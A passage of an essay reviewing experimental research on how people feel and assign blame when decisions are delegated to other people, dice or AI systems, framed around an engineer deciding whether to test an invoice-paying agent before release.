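Either dictator could have guaranteed the fair outcome alone. Similarly, if the agent can pay the forged invoice only when both the engineer and the accounting firm leave the broad permissions switched on, either of them can prevent the payment. Two such safeguards are meant to make harm less likely, and they do if each party is as careful as it would have been alone. If each would carelessly leave the permissions on 26% of the time, and they decide independently, both do so in about 7% of cases. If sharing the decision raises each party's rate to 65%, both do so in about 42% of cases, which is worse than the 26% for one party deciding alone. Real engineers will not behave exactly like these students, but the calculation shows how much the benefit of a second check depends on neither party relying on the other.

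*Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) examined a separate question, how outsiders divide the blame for a shared decision. Five people voted in turn between a fair and an unfair split, and recipients could punish each voter separately. Recipients punished people who had voted for the unfair split, especially the person who cast the deciding vote. On average, they did not punish the first person to vote that way more heavily for going first, though a small group of recipients singled that person out and some hardly punished anyone. Voters partly understood how blame worked, and some used their position in the order to leave the deciding vote to someone else. A developer acts early in her chain, so this pattern suggests that most people would blame whoever made the last decision that could have stopped the payment, rather than her.

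## Experiments with dice, coins and uncertain outcomes

When a dictator handed the decision to another person, recipients mostly blamed that person, who had made the last free choice. A die makes no choices, and nobody can punish it. If intermediaries reduce the blame on others only by taking it themselves, leaving an unfair split to chance should not reduce the blame on the dictator.

### Letting a die decide

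Bartling and Fischbacher tested this in a version of their game where the dictator could either choose a split herself or leave the choice to a computerised die instead of a person. Everyone knew the die had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. Human delegates had picked it 40% of the time, so the two versions are easy to compare. The table shows the average number of points that recipients took from the dictator.

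| What happened | Human delegate available | Die available |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 4.64 |
| Dictator delegated, and the result was unfair | 1.31 | 2.98 |
| Dictator delegated, and the result was fair | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Delegating to a die reduced the dictator's punishment by about a third, compared with more than two thirds for delegating to a person. With a human delegate, recipients took about as many points from the two players combined when the dictator delegated (5.27) as when she chose unfairly herself (5.02), so they had shifted blame from the dictator to the delegate. With the die, the total fell from 4.99 points to 3.66, so some of the blame disappeared.

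Recipients took five times as many points from the dictator who rolled an unfair split as from the one who rolled a fair split, although both had done the same thing. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2009) found something similar in a game where one player divided money by choosing among three loaded dice. The other player could see which die she had chosen, but still responded strongly to how it landed. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) suggests why. People in that experiment most often preferred equal chances before the uncertainty was resolved and equal outcomes afterwards. An engineer who releases an untested agent may therefore think of it as a reasonable gamble, while the customer who loses $5,000 judges her by the loss.

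Of the 33 dictators who could use the die, 39% did. That is fewer than the 56% who delegated to a person, but the difference could be due to chance. Using the die was the most profitable choice, earning an average of 5.07 points, compared with 4.82 for choosing fairly and 4.36 for choosing unfairly.

The dictators who used the die seem to have been people who would otherwise have chosen the fair split. When recipients could punish, 63% of dictators chose the fair split if they had to decide themselves, but only 27% did if they could use the die. The share who chose the unfair split hardly changed (38% without the die and 33% with it). Because each delegated decision carried a 40% risk of the unfair split, recipients' overall chance of getting it was about 49% with the die, up from 38%. With just over 30 groups in each version, this increase in harm is uncertain, but the fall in fair choices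 is large. When nobody could punish, the dictators who delegated to another person were also those who would otherwise have been fair.

### How much responsibility does chance leave behind?

Bartling and Fischbacher measure a player's responsibility as that player's share of the increase in the probability of the bad outcome. By this measure, a dictator who delegated to a person had almost no responsibility. Chance gets no share, because they assume that only people can be responsible, and nobody is responsible if the bad outcome doesn't happen. When a dictator delegates to a die and the roll is unfair, she is fully responsible if delegating had raised the probability of the unfair split, since no other player raised it, and not responsible at all if delegating had lowered it.

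Whether delegating to the die raises the probability of the unfair split depends on what other dictators do. Suppose a fraction α choose the unfair split themselves and a fraction δ use the die. Before a dictator acts, the unfair split has probability α + 0.4δ. Delegating changes this to 0.4, which is an increase only if α/(1 − δ) < 0.4, meaning that fewer than 40% of the dictators who decide for themselves choose unfairly. In the experiment, 11 of those 20 dictators (55%) did, so delegating lowered the probability of the unfair split from about 49% to 40%. By this calculation, the dictators who delegated bore no responsibility, but recipients still took 2.98 points from them when the roll was unfair.

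Bartling and Fischbacher avoided this result by using beliefs about the game, which they collected from 32 other participants. Half believed that more than 40% of the dictators who decided for themselves would choose unfairly, which implies a score of 0, while the other half's beliefs imply a score of 1. The average is 0.5, fairly close to the 64% of the full punishment that dictators actually received. In the case of the human delegate, the dictator's share based on these beliefs was only 2%.

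Using recipients' beliefs is reasonable, since they did not know the real frequencies when they decided. But the measure's good fit for the die depends on observers disagreeing about what is normal. The measure compares the dictator with what people in her position usually do, so it assigns no responsibility to anyone who does slightly less harm than usual. If most firms released agents that paid one forged invoice in five, an engineer whose agent paid one in ten would score zero. Many recipients probably applied a stricter standard and compared the dictator's choice with the fair split she could have chosen.

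In another version of the game, the dictator could choose the fair split or delegate to a person, but could not choose the unfair split herself. This resembles the case of the engineer, who would never pay a forged invoice herself. The measure assigns the dictator a larger share of the responsibility here, 20% based on participants' beliefs, because the unfair split could not happen unless she delegated. Recipients took 1.53 points from her and 2.85 from the delegate, so she received 35% of the punishment. The measure again predicted the right direction but underestimated her share. Across all the one-shot versions with punishment, it explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of bad intentions and 21% for a measure of unequal outcomes.

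### What a coin does for the person who flips it

Punishment shows how responsible recipients thought the dictator was, whereas the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied how people judge themselves when they use chance. Participants divided two tasks, one more attractive than the other, between themselves and a stranger. Of those who chose to flip a coin, 85–90% got the better task. A fair coin would have given it to about half, so roughly 70–80% of those who lost the toss must have ignored or reinterpreted the result.

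People who flipped a coin rated their decision as more moral, and felt less guilty, than people who took the better task without flipping. Honest winners could have produced this difference, since they had nothing to feel guilty about, but Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, found no support for that explanation. Nor did they find support for the idea that people cheated because social standards were not prominent enough in their minds. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people might deceive themselves. They might misperceive what they did as moral, or they might avoid comparing it with their standards. The paper's first two studies documented the importance of avoiding the comparison.

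This is some of the best evidence that a chance device can change how people feel about a selfish choice. It does not quite show that they feel less responsible, because someone can think a decision was fair and still regard it as entirely her own. The results also do not show that people planned to cheat. They may have flipped the coin hoping to get the better task with a clear conscience, and looked for excuses only after they lost. Similarly, an engineer could release the agent hoping that no forged invoice arrives, and decide only after one does that nobody could have foreseen it.

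People who benefit from leaving something to chance also overestimate how fair others will think it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which a proposer could offer to split $10 equally, offer to keep $8, or have a coin decide between the two. If the receiver rejected the offer, both got nothing. The coin raised the proposer's expected share, and 81% of proposers called it fair, compared with 51% of receivers. Proposers estimated that 76% of receivers would call it fair, while receivers estimated 46%.

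### When a computer may have decided first

In the die treatment, recipients knew that the dictator had left the decision to chance. Dana, Weber and Kuang, who also tested dictators in pairs so that each could share responsibility with the other, ran a version in which the recipient could not tell whether the dictator or a computer had chosen. If the dictator took too long, the computer cut her off and picked one of the two splits at random. More dictators chose selfishly than when there was no cutoff, and several let the computer cut them off although they seem to have had enough time to choose.

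In Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), dictators could not control whether chance decided the outcome. As Bartling and Fischbacher describe the experiment, a random device sometimes replaced the dictator's decision with an outcome that was bad for the recipient, who could not see whether this had happened. Dictators tended to use this uncertainty to hide their own choice of the bad outcome.

Dictators need not feel less responsible to produce either result. A dictator who picks the unfair split herself knows she did it, and the random device helps her mainly by hiding this from the recipient. In the engineer's rule, that lowers *s*, the sanction she expects. This makes it harder to explain the dictators who let the clock run out, since they gave up a choice they could have made just as secretly. They may have wanted to avoid seeing themselves as selfish, or they may have been too slow to choose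 in time.

An experiment by Charness (2000), which Bartling and Fischbacher also cite, points in the opposite direction. Workers responded more generously to their employer when a random process had set their wage than when a neutral third party had. Charness argues that workers whose wage was random cannot avoid full responsibility for the final result, whereas a third party can take some of it. This also fits the comparison between the die and the human delegate. People might therefore behave better when a chance device replaces another person in the chain, although they may behave worse when it replaces their own direct control.

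### Choosing not to know

In the same paper, Dana and colleagues reported a better-known experiment on what they called moral wiggle room. A dictator chose between $6 and $5 for herself. In one of two equally likely states, taking $6 left the recipient with $1 and taking $5 left the recipient with $5. In the other, the recipient's payoffs were reversed, so taking $6 was best for both. The dictator could find out which state applied by clicking a button, at no cost.

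A dictator who cares about the recipient has good reason to click. She may learn that she can take the extra dollar without hurting anyone, and if not, she can still choose the fair split. But 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. When taking the $6 hurt the recipient, 37% of the dictators who had the option to click chose the fair split, compared with 74% of those who saw the payoffs from the start. Spiekermann points out that concern for how the money is distributed can't explain this reversal, since anyone with that concern would click.

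Some participants may have disliked the extra click or the wait. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both by replacing the button with two paper folders. Dictators had to open one of them, and the labels said which folder would reveal the recipient's payoffs and which would not. The researchers also arranged the payments so that they never learned who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment had only 27 dictators, but Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, had 213 participants and used a children's hospital as the recipient. Selfish choices rose by 38 percentage points, from 17% to 55%, almost the same increase as in the original experiment.

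Not every experiment has found this effect. In a very similar one by Lind and colleagues, 78% of dictators chose to look at the payoffs, and hiding them did not significantly change how many chose selfishly. The size of the effect probably depends on details of the setting that nobody has identified yet.

Many people will not click a button to find out whether they are hurting someone, even when the click is free, so the engineer may well not give up two weeks and a bonus to test her agent. Spiekermann argues that people have an obligation to inquire when they can easily get morally important information. Two weeks of testing is not easy, but it is a small sacrifice compared with the $20,000 in expected losses that the engineer's first 1,000 customers face.

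People who choose ignorance may not feel guilty about it. Spiekermann and Weiss (2013) suggest that some sincerely believe fairness demands less when the consequences are uncertain. If so, the engineer may accept that she is responsible for the agent and still think it is fine to release it untested, because she doesn't know that it will harm anyone. Asking her how responsible she feels would not reveal the problem.

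People do not always act fairly even when they see the consequences. Among dictators who chose to look and learned that taking the $6 would hurt the recipient, 25% took it in the original experiment and 60% in Larson and Capra's. Each percentage is based on only a handful of people, and the difference is not statistically significant. In both experiments, about a quarter of the dictators who saw the payoffs without having to ask chose selfishly, which supports compulsory tests slightly more than optional ones.

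### Risk as a reason to keep the money

The engineer might run the tests and find nothing. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, studied whether people use this kind of risk as an excuse to give less. A donation that may achieve nothing is worth less, so someone who gives less to a risky cause may simply be sensible. Exley therefore had to separate ordinary caution from excuses.

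The experiment first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each participant valued as much as $10 for herself. Suppose this was $20 for one participant. She then valued a 95% chance of giving the Red Cross $20 in two ways. In one, she compared it with a certain donation to the Red Cross, so none of her own money was at stake and she had no use for an excuse. In the other, she compared it with a certain payment to herself, so the risk could serve as an excuse to take the money. On average, the 5% risk reduced the value of the donation by 8% in the first comparison and 32% in the second. With those reductions, our participant would value the risky donation as much as a certain donation of $18.40, but would give it up for any payment to herself above $6.80, although she had valued the certain $20 donation at $10.

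Participants became *more* tolerant of risk when the risky payment went to them and the certain one went to charity. A 50% chance of getting nothing reduced the value participants placed on their own lottery by only 40%, but reduced the value they placed on the charity's lottery by 60%. When their interests and the charity's didn't conflict, both values fell by about 50%. Exley found similar results when the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

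The engineer's decision whether to run the tests is also a choice between a sure gain for herself and an uncertain benefit to others. If she feels fully responsible, the harm that testing would prevent counts for $5,000 in her decision, and the sanctions she expects add $500. An excuse as large as the one Exley found would reduce the $5,000 by about a quarter, to $3,700. The total would then be $4,200, slightly more than the $4,000 she would gain by releasing now, so she would still test, but a slightly larger excuse could change her mind. In this example she feels as responsible as before but gives more weight to the possibility that the tests achieve nothing.

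The effect may be smaller than Exley measured. When Ahumada and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer probabilities and a different charity, having their own money at stake reduced participants' valuation of risky donations by an average of 4.7 percentage points across all levels of risk, compared with 9.8 in the original. The effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.03), but they could not reproduce the finding that people become more tolerant of risks to themselves. Each experiment's main analysis used fewer than 60 people.

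The replication also found no sign that some people are generally prone to excuses. Exley had reported that participants who used risk as an excuse were more likely to avoid information in the hidden-payoff game. That connection did not appear in the replication, though people who were openly selfish in one task tended to be selfish in the other. A company therefore could not expect to solve the problem by screening out engineers who make excuses, since an engineer who never avoids a test result might still dismiss a small risk.

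These participants all knew the exact probabilities, but the engineer does not. Economists call unknown odds *ambiguity*, and Exley cites work by Haisley and Weber (2010) on how people interpret it in their own favour. An engineer who has run no tests can tell herself that her agent pays one forged invoice in a thousand, and nobody, including her, can show that she is wrong. After two weeks of testing, she would at least have an estimate. Ambiguity is therefore a more flexible excuse than the known risk in Exley's experiment, and she can keep it by not testing.

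### Where a language model fits

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the engineer's agent resembles the die in that it might pay a forged invoice on one run and flag the same invoice on the next. But unlike a dictator in the Zurich experiment, who could not change the die's odds, the engineer can influence the agent's odds through the instructions and permissions she writes and by fixing the faults that testing would find. The odds also depend on what the email says.

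The agent also resembles a delegate, because it reads the invoice, compares it with earlier ones and can explain why it paid. In Oexl and Grossman's (2013) experiment, where intermediaries could not prevent the harm, recipients blamed an intermediary who picked between two unfair splits, but not one who could only start a random draw between them. If appearing to choose is enough to attract blame, people may blame the agent too, even though they can't take points from it.

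The two comparisons lead to different predictions. If the proportions from Zurich carried over, an engineer would keep about two thirds of the blame she would get for paying the forged invoice herself if her agent counted as a die, and less than a third if it counted as a delegate. Her own feelings could follow either pattern, or neither if she thinks of the agent as a tool she built. She might also blame bad luck when the agent pays a thief and credit good design when it catches one. Researchers have to put such a machine between a person and a victim to find out whether people treat it as a die or as a delegate.

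## What people feel, and whom others blame, when a machine is involved

In Zurich, dictators avoided most of their punishment by delegating to a person, who was punished instead, but avoided much less by leaving the choice to a die. Other researchers have put computers, robots and AI systems in a similar position and asked people how responsible they feel. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare people who work with a machine to people who work with another human, and others compare them to people who act alone. The second comparison matters more here, because the question is whether an engineer feels less responsible for harm to a fraud victim when a machine stands between them.

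### Sharing a decision with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, used the game in which Dana, Weber and Kuang had found that dictators were much more selfish in pairs. In a pair, the unfair split happened only if both dictators chose it. The fair split gave everyone €10, and the unfair one gave each dictator €12 and the recipient €2. Kirchkamp and Strobel compared lone dictators, pairs, and pairs in which a computer made one dictator's choice and a passive participant received that dictator's money. The dictators knew that the computer chose unfairly as often as human dictators had in earlier sessions.

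Each version had about 60 dictators. Before they learned the outcome, they rated on scales from 0 to 100 how responsible and how guilty they would feel if the unfair split happened. The table shows how far the average ratings fell below those of lone dictators. The figures for the computer come from subtracting one published difference from another.

| Rating | With a human partner | With a computer partner |
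|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the unfair outcome | 14.1 lower | 16.4 lower |
| Responsibility for the recipient's payoff | 5.5 lower | 8.6 lower |
| Guilt | 5.0 lower | 4.0 lower |

Replacing the human partner with a computer did not significantly change any of these ratings. But dictators with either kind of partner felt less responsible for the outcome than lone dictators. The 95% confidence interval for the drop with a human partner is 7.6 to 20.5 points, so the slightly larger drop with a computer is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in guilt and in responsibility for the recipient's payoff are too small to distinguish from zero. Dictators with a partner also rated the partner's responsibility next to their own, which may have encouraged them to divide it.

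The published version, Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), reports no treatment effect on responsibility or guilt. Yet Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), a conference abstract with the same title, reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". All the sessions took place in 2016, so new data probably don't explain the change. The abstract may have referred to the drop in responsibility between deciding alone and deciding with another person, or to the one rating on which human and computer partners clearly differed. Dictators felt 18.7 points more responsible for the partner's earnings when a computer decided for the partner, who then couldn't protect those earnings. The partner gains from the unfair split, so this rating is weak evidence about responsibility for harm.

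The dictators' choices changed less than their feelings did. They chose selfishly least often when deciding alone, more often with a computer and most often with another person, but none of these differences was significant. Kirchkamp and Strobel had three times as many dictators in each version as Dana and colleagues did, and they found a much weaker pattern, so sharing a decision probably affects behavior less than the original experiment suggested.

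Felt responsibility could fall without changing what the engineer does. A slider rating is not literally a share of responsibility, but if we treat it as her felt share *r*, a drop of 16 points lowers *r* from 1 to 0.84. By the rule for her choice, with 1,000 customers she skips the tests only when *r* is below 0.7, so she still tests the agent.

The dictators also rated how responsible their partner would be. They rated a computer about 15 points lower than a human partner, but they did not rate themselves as more responsible to make up for it. Some responsibility therefore seems to have disappeared, as some punishment did when a die replaced the delegate in Zurich. The lower ratings for the computer came mainly from dictators who had chosen the fair split. Those who had chosen selfishly rated the computer and the person more similarly, perhaps because it was useful to them to hold the computer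 responsible.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman found a similar connection when dictators divided $10 and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer. They gave the recipient significantly less than the other dictators did, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. People with a stronger concern for others were also more likely to use it, which fits the earlier evidence that delegation appeals to scrupulous people. But the dictators chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so some may have first decided to give less and then looked for a way to feel better about it. Experiments on cheating through machines test conduct more directly.

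### An AI colleague in place of a human one

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people place more responsibility on a human who works with an AI than on one who works with another human. About 1,800 people across four studies read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI system. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, without establishing which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility using sliders, with 100 meaning that the person they were judging was fully responsible.

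Some participants imagined themselves in the team, while others judged a fictional employee.

| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with a human | Paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first study) | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified client information | Another employee | 51 | 65 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 54 | 65 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
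| Discrimination (fourth study) | Oneself | 45 | 56 |
| Discrimination (fourth study) | Another employee | 55 | 64 |

The shift appears in every row, whether people judged themselves or someone else, and was about as large for a filing error as for falsified information. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to autonomy, arguing that people see an AI as acting within limits set by others and the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants gave those ratings after dividing the responsibility, so some may have rated the AI as less autonomous to match their earlier answer. The third study tested whether people took on more responsibility because working with an AI threatened their self-worth, and found no sign of this.

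This seems to support the argument that a machine increases felt responsibility because nobody else can answer for the harm. But the slider measures a share of responsibility, so someone who thinks an AI can't be responsible will move it towards herself even if she feels no worse than she would have with a human colleague. Kirchkamp and Strobel used separate scales, and ratings of the partner fell when the partner was a computer while dictators' ratings of themselves hardly moved, which suggests this happens. The loan studies also had no version in which the employee worked alone, so they can't show whether adding an AI raises or lowers felt responsibility overall. People who judged themselves still assigned the AI between 41% and 52% of the responsibility.

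People's answers also varied widely around the averages. In the first study, the standard deviation was 33 points for people paired with an AI and 24 for those paired with a colleague, and in the second study the spread was also wider with an AI. Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators also varied more in how they divided responsibility with a computer than with a person. People broadly agree that two human colleagues should share the blame about equally, but they don't agree on how to divide it between a person and a machine. In a team of ten engineers, a few might therefore feel entirely responsible for an agent's mistake while others hardly feel responsible at all, so the team's average would describe neither group well.

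People also tend to judge themselves more leniently than they judge other people. Dong and Bocian (2024), whose work on self-serving attribution Nyilasy and colleagues cite, found differences of this kind when an AI was involved. An AI might make such leniency easier, since it can't object. In a rough test of this, the fourth loan study found that people paired with an AI assigned themselves 8.5 points less than observers assigned to an employee in the same position. The gap was 9.8 points for people paired with a human colleague, so they were lenient towards themselves in both cases, and no more so with an AI. However, they only imagined the mistake and had no bonus or job to protect.

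According to Kirchkamp and Strobel's summary, Moon and Nass (1998) found that people who felt dissimilar to a computer tended to blame it for failures and take the credit for successes, while those who felt similar to it did the reverse. An engineer who has spent a year building an agent may well identify with it, and if so, she might be slower to blame it than a client who first used it last week.

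### When the machine narrows the choice

An AI can also act as an intermediary by limiting what a person can do. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants watched a video from the drone, saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever they did, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

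People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Having any alternative therefore seems to have mattered more than having many. People with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. It is reasonable that they felt they had contributed less, but odder that they felt they had known less, because everyone had watched the same videos with the same instruments. Those with one option chose faster, so they may have paid less attention once the AI had in effect decided for them, and they may also have been looking for an excuse.

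Participants could refuse any action, but they refused in fewer than 2% of decisions because refusing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices, options that make overseers feel responsible without giving them any real influence. The engineer could add a similar option, a button that asks the client to approve each payment. Unlike the drone's overseer, the client can prevent the loss by refusing. But if she has 200 invoices to approve before lunch and no information about which look suspicious, the button makes her responsible without giving her much control.

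The results apply mainly to the client who approves payments, because the engineer decides which options other people will have. Restricting the overseer to one option also made decisions more accurate, because the simulated AI never removed the right action on the first nine flights. A developer could therefore have good reason to give users fewer choices, even though this makes them feel less responsible. She would have to test the system to make sure it deserved that much trust.

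### Feeling in control

Felt responsibility partly depends on a person's sense of agency. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but according to *Sense of Agency* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the question can seem bizarre when nobody else could have caused the event. So they also use indirect measures, such as how short the delay between an action and its effect seems. By that measure, commanders who ordered shocks showed no greater sense of agency than when they only watched.

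That result did not mean that commanders were indifferent, because commanders and agents gave similar answers on average when Caspar and colleagues asked how bad they had felt about the shocks. Participants also judged the delay slightly longer when the victim received a shock than when she did not (476 milliseconds against 463). People may therefore feel less agency over harmful effects even when their role stays the same.

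Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, used both kinds of measure. Participants watched a circle grow on the screen and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red first. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others they worked with a virtual partner called Bobby, which was programmed to step in on up to 30% of trials. After each trial, participants rated their control from 1 to 100. A tone also sounded when they stopped the circle, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Participants held down a key for as long as they thought this delay had lasted. A score of 1 means they reproduced the delay exactly. A lower score means it felt shorter than it was, which the researchers took as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

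| Condition | Control, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Perceived delay, first experiment | Perceived delay, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watches | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, participants reported less control, but they also felt the delay was shorter, which suggests more agency. These results cover only trials in which they stopped the circle themselves, and pressing the key had the same effect whether or not Bobby was there, so they were not simply reporting that Bobby had stopped it. When Bobby could only watch, their ratings were about the same as when they worked alone.

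Le and colleagues suggest that a rating is a conscious judgment of the whole situation, including what a partner might have done, while the perceived delay reflects a more basic link between one's own action and its effect. Le told Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, that thinking about what the partner might do interferes with people's own decision to act. She thinks the shorter delay reflects an unconscious process that helps people tell their own actions from the partner's.

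The lower ratings may also reflect pivotality, or how much the outcome depended on the person's own action. Someone working alone knows that the circle will turn red unless she presses the key, but with Bobby there she knows that it might have stopped anyway. She can reasonably say that less depended on her, even though her key press worked as well as before. The engineer would be in the same position if she knew that the client's bank had a fraud filter that might catch a forged invoice. She could feel less in control of the outcome without misunderstanding anything.

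The evidence that the delay felt shorter is fairly weak. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times as likely if Bobby affected the perceived delay as if he did not, and adding the second experiment raised this to 3. Other research on machines has produced different patterns:

- In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, more automation made delays feel longer and also lowered people's ratings of agency, so the two measures agreed.
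- *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which the shortening of the perceived delay disappeared with a computer partner, even when participants knew that they had caused the effect themselves.
- *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* reports that agency, measured through perceived delays, fell sharply when 28 participants worked with a servomotor, a simple motorised device.
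- *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that perceived delays were related to people's sense of agency when they worked with another human but not when they worked with a computer.

Some researchers also argue that the delay between two events feels shorter whenever people see one cause the other, whether or not anyone intended it. A difference of a few milliseconds is therefore weak grounds for concluding that engineers feel more responsible than they admit.

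The ratings are more consistent. In three experiments in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people reported less control with a partner than alone, whether they thought the partner was a human, a robot or a preprogrammed computer. Ciardo and colleagues (2020) found that a physical robot also lowered the ratings but a mechanical pump did not. A device may therefore reduce the control people feel only if it seems able to make decisions. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* suggests this may be because people keep track of what another intentional agent might do, but not what a simple machine might do. An agent that reads emails and explains its decisions looks more like something with intentions than a pump does.

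Control and responsibility are different, and nobody asked Le's participants how responsible they felt. The participants also lost only their own points. Dolan reports the lower ratings as a drop in felt responsibility, but this is an interpretation.

### How others assign the blame

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) examined whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. Each of 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant in one version and, in the other, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. One randomly chosen answer determined whether a third person received extra money. That person could raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what she would do in each case.

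| What happened | Human delegate available | Algorithm available |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer failed | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| Delegate's answer failed | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |
| Own answer succeeded | +€2.03 | +€2.38 |
| Delegate's answer succeeded | +€2.09 | +€2.70 |

The average adjustment was a reward in every case, even after a failure. When an algorithm failed, delegators received 44 cents more than they would have if they had failed at the task themselves, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). When a human delegate failed, the difference was 10 cents and could easily have been due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

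Their test does not quite establish this, because it compares each kind of delegation with doing the task oneself. People received €1.30 on average after an algorithm failed and €0.83 after a human delegate failed, but individual amounts varied so widely that a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. People in the algorithm version were also more generous overall, including towards those who had used their own answers. The experiment therefore suggests that machines may offer some protection from blame, but the effect is small and needs a larger replication.

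The participants did not take advantage of it. Of those who could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and the difference was not significant. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is when delegating was likely to help the third person. The dictators in Zurich, by contrast, were much more likely to delegate when recipients could punish them. Perhaps people are more practiced at avoiding blame through other people than through algorithms, or perhaps there was little blame to avoid in a puzzle task where nobody gained by hurting anyone.

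An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl suggests the opposite. As Kirchkamp and Strobel describe it, participants made a decision that affected someone else and could delegate it to a person or to an algorithm that copied people's past behavior. Only 27% chose the algorithm. Impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to the algorithm, whatever the outcome. Observers may therefore accept delegating puzzles to a machine but disapprove of delegating moral decisions to one. If so, they might excuse the engineer's agent for misreading a date, but not for deciding whether a widow's late payment deserves a penalty.

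Kirchkamp and Strobel also asked recipients how responsible the dictators were. Recipients held lone dictators more responsible than dictators who decided with a computer (p = 0.006). Asked to imagine a computer in place of one of two human dictators, recipients held the remaining dictator just as responsible as before. Both results are similar to those for the responsibility dictators felt themselves. Recipients held the computer itself much less responsible than a human partner.

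The loan studies gave a different result because observers had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility. They assigned about 65% of it to an employee who had worked with an AI, compared with just over half when both team members were human. The technology researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they can absorb the blame for accidents they had little power to prevent. But Feier and colleagues also cite research by Shank and colleagues in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI less than humans in all-human teams. Whether working with a machine protects someone from blame probably depends on how much control observers think she had and whether they can blame anyone else.

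People may also assign credit differently from blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they strongly regarded the assistants as tools. People gave active assistants more credit than blame. Someone who relies on an AI could therefore lose more of the credit for a good outcome than of the blame for a bad one. Feier and colleagues, however, found that delegators received about as much credit for a machine's success as for their own.

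### Blame for the developer

Almost none of this research covers the person who built the machine. The computer in Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment had no visible author apart from the experimenters. The sliders in the loan studies ran from the employee to the AI, so an observer who thought the developer had been careless had to assign that responsibility elsewhere. The 65% is therefore not evidence that the engineer would escape blame when a clerk at the accounting firm works alongside her agent.

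After the drone crashed, Faas and colleagues asked the overseers to rate, on separate scales, how responsible they themselves, the AI and the AI's developer were. The overseers held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. Those with six options felt more responsible than those with one, but ratings of the developer did not differ significantly with the number of options. If clients think the same way, the engineer can't expect to shift much of the blame to them by adding an approval button. But the overseers had a reason to blame someone else, and they read nothing about how carefully the developer had tested the system. Someone who knew that the engineer had skipped two weeks of tests for a bonus might judge her much more severely.

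People are not necessarily less angry because they cannot punish a machine. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for cases in which people want to punish someone for a harm but find nobody who deserves it. Feier and colleagues note that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers, who had nothing to do with the crash. In such a case, a developer could face more anger than she deserves, or she could avoid it because people can find a car on the street more easily than they can find her.

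How developers see their own responsibility is harder to infer from these experiments. Friedman (1995), cited by Kirchkamp and Strobel, comes closer than most because it interviewed computer science students about computer errors. Of these students, 83% attributed some form of agency to the computer, such as making decisions or having intentions, and 21% held it morally responsible for wrongdoing. Their technical education evidently did not stop some of them from thinking a computer can be at fault, even though computers in 1995 could not read an invoice or explain why they had paid it.

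## What people do when they instruct or train a machine

Developers decide how their machines behave, whereas Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators had no say in how the computer behaved, nor did the people overseeing the simulated drone in what its AI greyed out. The closest laboratory analogues of developers' work are experiments in which people write a machine's rules, choose what it learns from or set its goal, and then earn money from what it does.

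### Four ways to report a die roll

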